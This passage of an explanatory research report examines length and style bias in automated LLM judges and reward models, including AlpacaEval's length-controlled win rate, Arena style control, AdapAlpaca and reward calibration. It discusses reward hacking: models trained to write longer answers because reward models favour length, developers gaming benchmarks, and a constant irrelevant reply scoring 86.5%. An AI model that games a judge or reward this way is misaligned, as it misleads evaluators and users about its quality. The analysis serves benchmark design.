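| o1-preview | 1,193 | 90.4 (2nd) | 81.7 (3rd) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 691 | 85.2 (3rd) | 86.4 (1st) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 567 | 79.3 (8th) | 82.2 (2nd) |
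| GPT-4-0314 (baseline) | 423 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Both Claude models wrote more than the baseline, so correcting for length alone should lower their scores. Their scores rose instead, which may be due to plainer formatting.

Style control raised Arena-Hard's Spearman correlation with Arena's ranking for hard English prompts from 0.949 to 0.986. Both figures use the style-controlled version of Arena's ranking, which gives the corrected benchmark an advantage. When neither ranking had style control, the correlation was 0.967. The gain over that figure is about half as large.

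### How Arena uses style control now

Style control has become a regular part of Arena's rankings. Arena's FAQ lists the ease of adding such features as one reason for using the Bradley–Terry model. Arena has also published the code that runs its leaderboards, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes an extension of the model that handles style. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), anyone can audit the leaderboard with this code and the public data. But Arena releases only a fraction of its data, so outsiders can check the method more easily than the exact ranking.

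In August 2025, Arena made the plain Bradley–Terry model, without style control, the default for its search leaderboard because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. The announcement implies that style control was already the default for chat.

Arena now uses the same regression to control for effects unrelated to style. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of its one-model chats into contests between two randomly chosen models. Voters in these contests favored the answer on the left and models from the same organization as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each effect in May 2026, when it began counting these votes.

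Each added term requires deciding what should not count as merit. In 2025, Arena experimented with terms for emoji and tone, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers by tone into five categories from very negative to very positive. With these terms, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But very negative answers also beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to make fun of them, so the tone was part of what they wanted.

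Loading time raises a similar difficulty. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on human votes that controls for length, Markdown and loading time. Users tended to prefer slower answers, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Controlling for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second to seventh. If the extra thinking improved its answers, part of that drop would penalize the model for the time it spent improving them.

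## Whether length can be separated from quality

The length-controlled win rate and style control both subtract an estimated effect of length from a score. The reasoning behind such corrections has four premises:

1. Length affects the verdict.
2. The effect is unwanted.
3. The verdicts show how large the effect is.
4. Subtracting the effect leaves a measure of quality.

These premises need separate tests. A judge might respond to length even if nobody can measure how strongly, and an exact measurement would not show whether users want the effect removed.

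### Whether length itself changes the verdict

Judges often rate longer answers higher, but those answers may be better. In the medical test in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the judges' rankings. In six-turn conversations, the rise was 3.00 places. The analysis compared answers to the same question ranked by the same judge and adjusted for which model wrote them. It could not hold the content fixed, so the longer answers may have included a warning or a dosage that the shorter ones left out.

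A stronger test changes only the length. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) tried this on reward models in *RATE* by having GPT-4o rewrite texts, but GPT-4o also makes changes it wasn't asked to make. In one test, the researchers added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then told GPT-4o to change only how each review began. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, so comparing the originals with the rewrites suggested that reward models dislike reviews that begin with a vowel.

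Reber and colleagues address this by having GPT-4o rewrite each answer twice, first changing the feature and then changing it back. They compare the two rewrites, which both have the typos corrected. In the vowel test, the measured effect was close to zero, as it should be. For length, this method gave much smaller effects than a plain comparison of long and short answers. They suggest that the apparent length bias of reward models may mainly come from such plain comparisons.

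The method assumes that the unrequested changes are the same in both directions. That is reasonable for typos but less so for length, because models tend to add facts when they lengthen an answer and drop them when they shorten one.

People respond to length too, or to something that comes with it. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write excellent, good and intermediate versions of 30 pieces of legal work, which practicing lawyers compared in pairs. The better version was also longer in 99.3% of pairs, so no analysis of these votes could separate length from quality.

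The researchers then reversed the lengths. They kept each excellent version and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer by as many words as it had been shorter. If the excellent version had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the new target was 1,300. The same lawyers judged 300 of these pairs, and the share who preferred the excellent version fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

Suppose length adds L points to the longer version's share and quality adds Q points to the better version's share. Then

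50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

which gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. About two thirds of the excellent versions' original lead therefore went with length. The estimate is rough: the 95% confidence interval for the share that did not go with length runs from 6% to 57%. Yang and colleagues also point out that the longer versions may contain more useful analysis, so some of the 13.3 points may be deserved.

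### Why verdicts alone cannot measure the bias

Suppose a judge prefers the long apple answer to the brief one 73% of the time. The two answers may be equally good, with the judge giving the long one a bonus of 1 in log-odds for its length, or the long answer may be better by 1 in log-odds, with no length bonus. Both explanations predict the same preference rate, σ(1) ≈ 73%.

Adding more answers does not help. The table includes the salt water answer and shows three explanations that fit the same verdicts.

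| Answer | Elaborated | Quality if the bonus is 0 | Quality if the bonus is 1 | Quality if the bonus is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lemon juice answer | Yes | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Brief lemon juice answer | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salt water answer | No | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In every column, the long answer beats the brief one 73% of the time and the salt water answer 88% of the time, and the brief answer beats the salt water answer 73% of the time. But the long answer is the best of the three in the first column, ties for first in the second, and ties for last in the third.

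Xu, Zeng and colleagues prove that this happens with any number of answers. Their formula gives each answer its own quality q and a number x, which is 1 if the answer is elaborated and 0 if it is not. The bonus for elaboration is c. Leaving out position bias, the chance that answer A beats answer B is

σ(q(A) − q(B) + c × (x(A) − x(B)))

Now pick any number t, add t to the quality of every elaborated answer, and subtract t from the bonus. The expression inside σ becomes

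(q(A) + t × x(A)) − (q(B) + t × x(B)) + (c − t) × (x(A) − x(B))

All the terms with t cancel, which leaves the original expression. This holds for every pair, so no set of verdicts can be evidence for one value of t over another. We can learn only the sum q + c × x, an answer's apparent quality, from the verdicts. The same proof works if x is the number of words.

The researchers confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts from four judges. They fixed the bonus at nine different values, refitted the qualities each time and measured how well the formula fit the verdicts. The fit was the same to four decimal places for all nine values. The largest sets had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest but contained no more information about the bonus.

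Position is easier to separate from quality than length is. An evaluator can show the same two answers in both orders, which changes their positions but not their quality.

Statisticians have long known about this kind of ambiguity, and Xu, Zeng and colleagues say their proof would not surprise anyone who works on the theory of testing. They object that researchers who correct judges for length report the length bonus as if they had measured it from the verdicts.

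### What a correction assumes instead

A program that fits this formula still produces a single value for the bonus, because of all the equally good fits, the method picks the one whose qualities and bonus are closest to zero overall. This bonus is roughly the average apparent quality of the elaborated answers minus that of the others.

In the table, the elaborated answer has an apparent quality of 1, and the other two, at 0 and −1, average −0.5, so the estimated bonus is about 1.5. Subtracting the bonus leaves the elaborated answer at −0.5, below the brief answer's 0. This correction assumes that elaborated answers are no better on average than the others.

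Xu, Zeng and colleagues used this method to estimate the fifteen judges' bonuses for elaboration. The assumption was sound for the answers about the Moon, where elaboration was almost unrelated to accuracy. For the five cheap judges with the largest bonuses, the correction raised the share of fully correct answers in the top five by 20 to 32 percentage points. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the share rose from 50% to 82%. Only two of these five judges had enough sets of answers for the gain to be statistically significant.

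Most of the stronger judges already ranked the correct answers at the top, so the correction changed nothing for them. It slightly lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score, from 93% to 87%. It also lowered the score of a simulated judge with no bias from 86% to 79%, because the program estimated a bonus that did not exist.

The correction did more damage where longer answers really were better. In SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, people tended to rate longer summaries higher. The method found 52% of the best summaries without the length correction and 43% with it. On Nectar, a collection with seven answers per prompt, the share fell from 58% to 52%. The Nectar result is weaker evidence because GPT-4 produced the ranking that counts as correct, and that ranking may have its own length bias.

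In simulations, the benefit shrank steadily as the correlation between length and true quality rose. It turned into harm at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending mostly on the strength of the judge's bias and the number of answers. An evaluator cannot look up this correlation for a new task, because calculating it requires knowing the true quality of the answers.

### Adding a few trusted labels

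Reliable verdicts on some answer pairs can supply the information needed to separate length from quality. Xu, Zeng and colleagues used LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, to learn how much to adjust GPT-4o-mini's verdicts for length and formatting. The adjustment raised agreement with the correct labels from 58% to 86% in the group where the longer answer was usually worse. Agreement on ordinary pairs hardly changed, from 94% to 93%.

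Labeling hundreds of pairs defeats much of the purpose of an automatic judge, so the researchers also tested a cheaper procedure:

1. Get trusted verdicts on a small number of pairs, from people or from a strong judge.
2. Rank the answers with and without the correction.
3. Use the correction only if it agrees with the trusted verdicts at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does.

With ten or more labels, this procedure never turned on the correction when length was a genuine sign of quality. The test covered 60 sets of answers, too few to rule out a failure rate of up to 6%. With five labels, it made 2 mistakes in 6,000 trials.

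The procedure was worse at detecting when the correction would help. With ten labels, it used the correction in only 34% of those cases, and with forty labels, in 59%. With forty labels, it found 76% of the top answers, while always using the correction would have found 85%.

Forty labels from a strong judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as the cheap judge's own comparisons. An evaluator can reuse the decision for similar tasks, so the extra cost soon becomes negligible. But if the strong judge shares the cheap judge's preference for length, its labels would support a correction too rarely, so at least some of the labels should come from people.

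### Showing the same content at two lengths

The other solution is to change what the judge compares. Xu, Zeng and colleagues wrote a terse and an elaborated version of each answer and assigned both the same quality in the formula. When the judge compares the two versions, the qualities cancel, and the chance that the elaborated one wins is σ(c), again ignoring position bias. If it wins 73% of the time, the bonus c is 1, and only the middle explanation in the apple table is consistent with that result.

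With eight pairs of versions, the best value of the bonus made the verdicts about 49,000 times as probable as the worst value in the tested range did. Adding more pairs strengthened the evidence. When the researchers instead assumed that every version had its own quality, all values of the bonus again made the same verdicts equally probable.

This design only works if both versions are equally good. The researchers could be fairly sure of that because the clauses they added contained no information. Equal quality is much harder to guarantee for ordinary answers, as the longer version of the exercise advice showed.

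The design also measures how a judge reacts to only one kind of added wording, empty clauses. A model's answers may be long for other reasons, such as extra examples or working code, so a bonus estimated from empty clauses may not be the right amount to subtract from that model's score.

### How far the proof reaches the length-controlled win rate

Unlike the formula in the proof, which gives every answer its own quality, AlpacaEval's regression gives each model one strength for all 805 instructions, plus an adjustment for how difficult each instruction is for the baseline.

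A change in a model's strength moves the prediction by the same amount on every instruction, while a change in its length coefficient moves it most where the two answers differ most in length. Because neither change can cancel the other, the verdicts determine the length coefficient.

But AlpacaEval's regression can estimate the length coefficient only by assuming that a model's longer answers are not also its better ones, apart from differences that the instruction term explains. This is an inference from the two formulas. If the regression more realistically gave each answer its own quality, it could not separate the effect of length from that of quality.

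Suppose a judge has no length bias. On half of the instructions, a model handles the task well, writes one standard deviation more than the baseline and wins 73% of the time. On the other half, it handles the task poorly, writes as much as the baseline and wins 27% of the time. Its raw win rate is 50%. If we leave out the instruction term and the penalty on large coefficients, the regression predicts that the model would win 27% of the time at equal length on every instruction, because that is its win rate where the lengths are equal. The length-controlled win rate is therefore 27%.

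A biased judge and a consistently mediocre model could produce exactly the same verdicts, and then 27% would be correct. If a model instead writes long, unfocused answers on the tasks it handles worst, the error is in the opposite direction and the regression underestimates the judge's length bias.

The instruction term solves part of this problem. If most models do well on an instruction, the regression attributes their success to the instruction rather than to length. The term cannot account for strengths that only one model has, such as unusual skill at poetry.

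If an unmeasured factor affects both the length and the verdict, the regression can't isolate the direct effect that interests Dubois and colleagues. How well a model understands a task could easily be such a factor. Arena calls its own analysis of style "observational" for the same reason.

The estimate also becomes fragile when nearly all of a model's answers are much longer than the baseline's. When the length difference exceeds two standard deviations, the length term is almost constant, much like the term for the model's strength, so the estimate depends on the penalty and on the few instructions where the lengths are closer.

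Results from Hu and colleagues may show this effect. They calculated length-controlled win rates for the answers that GPT-4 Turbo had written within five ranges of length:

| Average words | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7 | 43.8 |
| 355 | 47.3 | 47.4 |
| 541 | 62.6 | 51.0 |
| 708 | 71.2 | 54.3 |
| 913 | 67.0 | 36.2 |

The same model wrote all the answers, so a perfect correction would give similar scores unless the length limits changed the quality. The first four corrected scores are fairly close. From 708 words to 913, the raw win rate falls by 4 points and the length-controlled win rate by 18. The longest answers may be somewhat worse, but that alone does not explain why the length-controlled rate falls so much more than the raw one.

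### Choosing a baseline answer of the same length

Hu and colleagues' benchmark, AdapAlpaca, controls for length without the regression. It has five baseline answers to each AlpacaEval instruction, all written by GPT-4 Turbo, with one for each 200-word range up to 1,000 words. The judge compares the tested model's answer with the baseline answer in the same range, so a 450-word answer is compared with a baseline answer of 400 to 600 words.

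To test this, the researchers asked three models for concise answers, detailed answers, and answers that were detailed, relevant and logical. People and the judge then compared each version with AlpacaEval's ordinary baseline and with the length-matched one. The table gives the tested model's win rate in per cent.

| Model and version | People, ordinary baseline | Judge, ordinary baseline | Length-controlled | People, matched baseline | Judge, matched baseline |
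|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, all three qualities | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.7 | 11.1 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 46.1 | 50.8 | 38.6 | 42.0 | 43.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, all three qualities | 53.5 | 56.5 | 42.6 | 51.6 | 50.9 |
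| Qwen1.5-72B, concise | 9.2 | 13.2 | 31.0 | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| Qwen1.5-72B, detailed | 45.5 | 42.7 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 38.9 |
| Qwen1.5-72B, all three qualities | 46.6 | 48.9 | 40.6 | 43.2 | 44.0 |

For GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers, the length-controlled win rate is more than three times the win rate that human judges give against the ordinary baseline. Hu and colleagues conclude that the length-controlled win rate has inherent problems. AdapAlpaca's judge comes within about one point of human judges.

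This comparison puts the length-controlled win rate at a disadvantage, because that metric estimates the result for answers of equal length, while the people in the first column saw answers of different lengths. If the difference in length affected their votes, a score that removes that effect should not match those votes. AdapAlpaca has an easier test, because its judge and the human raters saw the same length-matched pairs.

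A fairer test compares the length-controlled win rate with the win rate the judge gives against the matched baseline. For the three versions of GPT-4 Turbo, the length-controlled rate is off by 7, 1 and 8 points, while the raw win rate is off by 12, 10 and 12. The correction therefore brings the score closer to the result of a real comparison at similar lengths, but some difference remains.

Even by this test, the length-controlled win rate is 20 points too high for Llama's concise answers and 24 points too high for Qwen's. These two results need some caution, however, because both models did worse against GPT-4 Turbo's short baseline answers than against its ordinary ones. That is strange, since the short answers had lost to the ordinary ones about four times out of five.

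In all nine rows, the length-controlled win rate is higher than the matched result for the concise versions and lower for the longer ones. These errors would occur if the regression counted some of the quality of longer answers as length bias.

Coarse matching could also contribute. A 20-word answer and a 190-word answer are in the same length range, so very short answers may still be compared with much longer ones and lose because they are shorter. That would make the matched win rates for concise answers too low.

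AdapAlpaca also compares models against different baseline answers. Models that write briefly are compared with short answers, which are easier to beat, and wordy models are compared with longer ones. A model with a high score against short answers would therefore not necessarily beat a model with a middling score against long ones. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of an answer may change when its length does.

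### Whether equal length is the right comparison

People's support for GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers rose from 10.8% to 29.6% when the opposing answers were shorter. Correcting for length makes sense if people preferred the longer answers merely for their length, but if those answers contained something they wanted to know, the correction removes part of what made them better.

Suppose one model mentions lemon juice and another also says to keep the apple in the fridge. The second answer is longer because it is more complete. Setting the length difference to zero treats the first model as if it had written a longer answer, but the regression cannot determine whether that answer would have mentioned the fridge.

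Dubois and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that people want to compare answers at equal length. They defend this partly by arguing that users usually think of a benchmark as testing a model, whereas length also depends on the prompt. A developer who plans to tell the model how much to write can reasonably ignore its default length, but the raw win rate may be more useful to someone who will read the model's default answers. In Hu and colleagues' data, that rate was always within about 5 points of the human votes against the ordinary baseline.

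Comparing answers of equal length can also hide the fact that both are too long, which users care about. In the example of the possibly offensive tweet, GPT-4 preferred the longer answer and people preferred the shorter one. AdapAlpaca replaced the shorter answer with a baseline answer about as long as the other, and people and GPT-4 then agreed. But both answers were now too long for a yes-or-no question. The length-controlled win rate has the same problem, since it can remove the advantage a model gained by writing too much but does not penalize the model for wasting the reader's time.

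## What happens when models are optimised for the score

When nobody is trying to lengthen answers, length can be a fair sign of quality, because an answer that covers more steps needs more words. Once developers know that a judge rewards length, they can make answers longer without covering more steps. Dubois and colleagues therefore warn that a feature that predicts human preferences at first may predict them less well after developers optimize for the score.

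Suppose four models answer the apple question, and two developers then make their models' answers more elaborate:

| Model | Useful points | Words at first | Words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 50 | 150 |
| B | 3 | 75 | 140 |
| C | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| D | 5 | 125 | 125 |

At first, the models rank in the same order by length as by useful points, so the Spearman correlation is 1. Afterwards it is −0.8, although the number of useful points in each answer has not changed.

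Optimising for the score can favour longer answers even when nobody adds words on purpose. Suppose a developer trains many versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest win rate. Across the versions, differences in quality change the win rate with a standard deviation of 1 point, and differences in length change it with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the two effects are independent and normally distributed, length accounts for 3² / (1² + 3²) = 90% of the winner's expected lead over the average version. If the winner scores 5 points above average, about 4.5 of those points would be expected to come from length.

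### Deliberate gaming and unplanned lengthening

A developer can game a benchmark by telling the model to give as much detail as possible. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) notes that developers have a motive to game benchmarks, because a high win rate helps to promote a new model.

Training can also make models wordier. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model scores longer answers higher, the language model's answers get longer even if the developer has never looked at AlpacaEval, so a ban on gaming the benchmark would not prevent this.

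Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair and lowers that of the rejected one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that if the preferred answers are systematically longer, this training pushes the model towards longer answers. SimPO, a variant of DPO, counters this by using the average log-probability per token instead of the total for the whole answer.

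### How much of the early gain was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences: human judgments of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical questions (Stack), and machine-generated preferences between replies in a conversation (RLCD).

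The researchers sorted the answers into ranges of 20 tokens and compared the average reward before and after training within each range. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length. For all three sets, the table gives the rise among answers of similar length as a share of the overall rise. Its last two columns show how often simulated raters from AlpacaFarm preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

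| Preferences | Tokens before | Tokens after | Share of reward gain at similar length (%) | Win rate, learned reward (%) | Win rate, length-only reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2 | 58 | 56 |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53 | 58 | 59 |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27 | 63 | 64 |

The 2% is uncertain because few of the WebGPT answers were as short after training as before. When the researchers kept the model closer to its original behavior, its answers averaged 120 tokens and the share rose to 15%. Stack's share may be high partly because its answers were already near the maximum length.

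For the last column, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

With WebGPT's target of 156 tokens, an answer of 156 tokens gets a reward of 1 and one of 78 tokens gets 0.5. Training on this formula worked about as well as training on the learned reward models. Length alone does not explain the raters' preferences, though. The length-only model's WebGPT answers averaged 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave 141 tokens but a win rate of only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a penalty for diverging from the original model prevented repetition, so the model learned to be more descriptive as it wrote more.

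"A Long Way to Go" traced most of the increase in answer length to the reward models, which turned a slight tendency to prefer longer answers in the training data into a strong one. In WebGPT's data, the longer answer was preferred in only 55.7% of pairs. Yet when the reward model scored eight answers to the same prompt, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. The reward models learned little from most pairs, and their most confident predictions tended to follow length.

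Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often helped on one dataset, Stack. The resulting model's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before training, and won 57% of comparisons with the ordinary RLHF model. On RLCD, balancing hardly reduced the reward model's correlation with length, and the resulting model won only 44% of comparisons.

### Preference training with length held closer

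A later test suggests that preference training can make answers better as well as longer. Hu and colleagues compared Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO. They measured win rates on AlpacaEval and on AdapAlpaca, their version with baseline answers similar in length to the tested model's.

| Size | Average words before and after | AlpacaEval before and after (%) | Gain | Matched lengths before and after (%) | Gain |
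|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204, 283 | 3.6, 8.3 | 4.7 | 5.8, 9.0 | 3.2 |
| 13B | 193, 277 | 4.4, 10.8 | 6.5 | 8.1, 13.2 | 5.1 |
| 70B | 184, 267 | 7.3, 15.7 | 8.3 | 10.9, 17.9 | 7.0 |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) lengthened the answers by 39% to 45%. The 70B model's AlpacaEval score rose by 8.3 points, or by 7.0 points when answer lengths were matched, so 84% of the gain remained. In log-odds, a fairer measure for scores this low, the 70B model kept about two thirds of its gain and the two smaller models kept slightly more than half of theirs.

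Even the matched comparison doesn't hold everything else equal, because many answers were compared with a different baseline answer after training. AdapAlpaca's first two length ranges meet at 200 words, and DPO raised the average answer length from around 200 words to well above that.

Newer models still get longer under this kind of training. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained Qwen3-4B on prompts from Arena users with a recent reward model. They scored it on Arena-Hard without style control and on AlpacaEval with length control:

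| Version of Qwen3-4B | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | Length-controlled AlpacaEval (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Ordinary training | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Length-aware training | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |

Ordinary training raised the smaller model's score by 19 points on Arena-Hard but lowered it by 6 on AlpacaEval, so a developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would have missed the loss. The benchmarks use different prompts, and AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate is less reliable for answers this long, so the loss may be partly an artifact. The larger Qwen3-8B improved on both benchmarks under ordinary training, from 77.2 to 90.6 on Arena-Hard and from 50.2% to 53.5% on AlpacaEval.

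The last row is stronger evidence that much of the extra length was unnecessary. In length-aware training, the program multiplies each reward by

1 / (1 + α × length / average length)

where the average covers several answers to the same prompt. The factor falls as an answer gets longer. Li, Lou and colleagues multiply instead of subtracting a penalty because subtraction lets a model gain reward by writing short, poor answers. With multiplication, an answer with a reward of zero gains nothing from being short.

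For chat, α was only 0.00133, so an answer of average length lost 0.13% of its reward and one twice as long lost 0.27%. This small difference matters because training rescales rewards within each group of answers, which can magnify it when the answers are about equally good. The resulting model matched the ordinary one on Arena-Hard with 42% fewer tokens.

### Which models rose and fell

When AlpacaEval introduced its length correction, the leaderboard changed in a way that looked like evidence of optimization. Dubois and colleagues published these results from March 2024, among others:

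| Model | Characters | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled (%) | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 | +20 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4 | 32.7 | +10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 | +5 |
| pairrm-Yi-34B-Chat | 2,195 | 31.2 | 28.8 | −8 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 | −8 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | −8 |

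The models that rose were mostly proprietary ones with short answers. The biggest falls were among open models that had gone through preference training. Dubois and colleagues say this fits the hypothesis that open models had exploited AlpacaEval's length bias. This is plausible because AlpacaEval was public and cheap to run, and the three models that fell all wrote longer answers than the baseline's 2,049 characters.

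But the table would look much the same if nobody had targeted AlpacaEval. All three models that fell have PairRM, an open model for ranking answers, in their names. If PairRM favored long answers, models trained or filtered with it would have become wordier on any prompt. The three models' scores also fell by only 2 to 5 points, and they dropped eight places largely because models with shorter answers gained more than 10 points.

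Samba-CoE-v0.2 appears in the results both with and without selection, in which the system writes 16 answers to each instruction and keeps the best. Selection raised its raw win rate from 21.8% to 27.0% and made its answers 7% longer. With length control, the gain was 3.9 points instead of 5.2, so most of it remained. Finding out whether developers had exploited the bias would require similar pairs for the models that fell, preferably with answers to prompts outside AlpacaEval as well.

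### Test prompts in the training data

A model can also score well because it was trained on the test data. Lyu and colleagues cite a finding that LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, contains a significant portion of AlpacaEval's data, presumably because some users pasted the benchmark's instructions into a public chat. A developer who trains on these conversations may unknowingly train on the test.

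An open-ended benchmark has no answer key to memorize, but a model can be trained on conversation logs that include another model's answer to each prompt, which may be good enough to imitate. Length control cannot detect this training, because it may improve the model's answers without changing their length.

Lyu and colleagues responded by keeping HREF's test instructions private and publishing a separate set for development. This prevents accidental training on the test, but a developer who could submit many versions to the leaderboard and keep the best might still select for the judge's preferences.

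### Calibrating a reward model

If reward models cause much of the lengthening, developers can try to correct the reward before training. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, do this without retraining the reward model. They assume that each reward is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length, and estimate the bias from the average reward of answers of similar length.

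Suppose a reward model gives the long apple answer 2.0 and the brief one 1.5. In a large collection of scored answers, those of about the same length as the long answer average 1.8, and those of about the same length as the brief one average 1.0. The method attributes the 0.8 difference between these averages to length and subtracts it from the original difference of 0.5. The calibrated difference is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the brief answer now ranks higher. To get smooth averages, the researchers fit a line around each length, giving more weight to answers of similar length and less to outliers.

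Like other corrections of this kind, the calculation assumes that longer answers are no better on average. Huang and colleagues allow for exceptions with an adjustable constant that removes only part of the estimated bias, but someone has to choose its value.

Across 33 reward models, calibration raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test where the better answer is already known, by an average of 3.1 points, compared with 2.2 for a fixed penalty per character. Calibrating GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts on AlpacaEval raised the benchmark's Spearman correlation with an early 2024 version of Arena's ranking from 0.927 to 0.974. The length-controlled win rate had a correlation of 0.975.

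They then used the rewards to choose preferred and rejected answers for DPO. These are the results for Llama 3 8B with one of two reward models:

| Reward used for training | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Characters | Average on eight other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 23.9 | 1,967 | 62.7 |
| Original | 41.8 | 2,404 | 60.5 |
| Fixed length penalty | 50.0 | 1,989 | 61.8 |
| Calibrated | 51.4 | 1,867 | 61.9 |

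The simple penalty produced most of the improvement over the original reward. The researchers also tested the models on eight other benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and similar skills, which do not depend on AlpacaEval's judge. DPO with the original reward lowered the average score on these benchmarks. Calibration recovered between about a third and two thirds of that loss in the four combinations of language model and reward model tested.

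Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, retested the calibration with five reward models, using each to pick the best of several answers. Across pooled answers to all AlpacaEval prompts, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five models now favored shorter answers, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before. On grade-school mathematics problems, all five favored longer answers. The length-controlled win rate fell for two reward models and rose for two others.

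The relation between length and reward across all prompts can mislead, because some prompts need long answers and others short ones. A correction can remove this overall relation and still be wrong for each prompt. This matters when a system picks the best answer, because it compares only answers to the same prompt.

Length corrections may also fail on data that differ from the data used to build them. In *One Bias After Another*, a correction applied to such data raised a reward model's correlation with length from 0.37 to 0.44.

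### When one correction leads to another bias

A correction can also work as intended for length and cause trouble elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with a reward model and subtracted a penalty for every token. The table compares no penalty with the strongest one:

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
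| Accuracy on open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, but the model's confidence became a poorer guide to whether its answer was right. The researchers attribute this to training that still rewarded features other than quality. They also say that a model trained to be brief drops its hedges, which makes it sound more confident.

Confidence rose much less than accuracy fell, so part of the damage may come from pushing too hard for short answers. The result also comes from one small model trained with a subtracted length penalty, the kind that Li, Lou and colleagues warn against. But the model would have passed a test that checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy.

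Flattery is another possible side effect. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight models to people Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a preference for brevity could favor them. But in the training experiment, the penalty did not significantly change how often the model gave in to users.

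Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a correction has worked. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and scores on the fixed answers, but different starting models. Training leads to a clean improvement in the first case, an improvement with a new bias in the second, a harmful new bias in the third and an overcorrection in the fourth. Knowing the true quality of every fixed answer would not help, because the trained model writes different answers.

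They therefore recommend testing the answers a model writes after training on the corrected reward, and tracking at least length, confidence and flattery along with quality. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to rule out a new bias. AlpacaEval does use the trained model's own answers, but a single win rate cannot show which features of those answers produced it.

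*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* reports that in 2024, giving the same irrelevant reply to every instruction achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Correcting for length doesn't remove the effects of the judge's other weaknesses, and the more developers optimize for the corrected score, the more they reward answers that exploit those weaknesses. Evaluators who correct for length therefore still need to read the top-scoring models' answers and look for features that nobody has thought to measure.

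## What agreement with human preferences shows

Calling a judge reliable can mean that it gives the same verdict when it repeats a comparison, that it agrees with people about individual pairs of answers, or that its benchmark ranks models as people would. A judge can pass any one of these tests and fail another.

### Repeating the same verdict

Norman and colleagues showed 17 judges the same pairs of answers three to five times. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, was the most repeatable. On MT-Bench, a single run gave the same verdict as the majority of its runs 99.5% of the time. But swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 19% of those pairs, and on 37% of the harder pairs in JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost as repeatable on MT-Bench, and swapping the order changed 12% of its verdicts.

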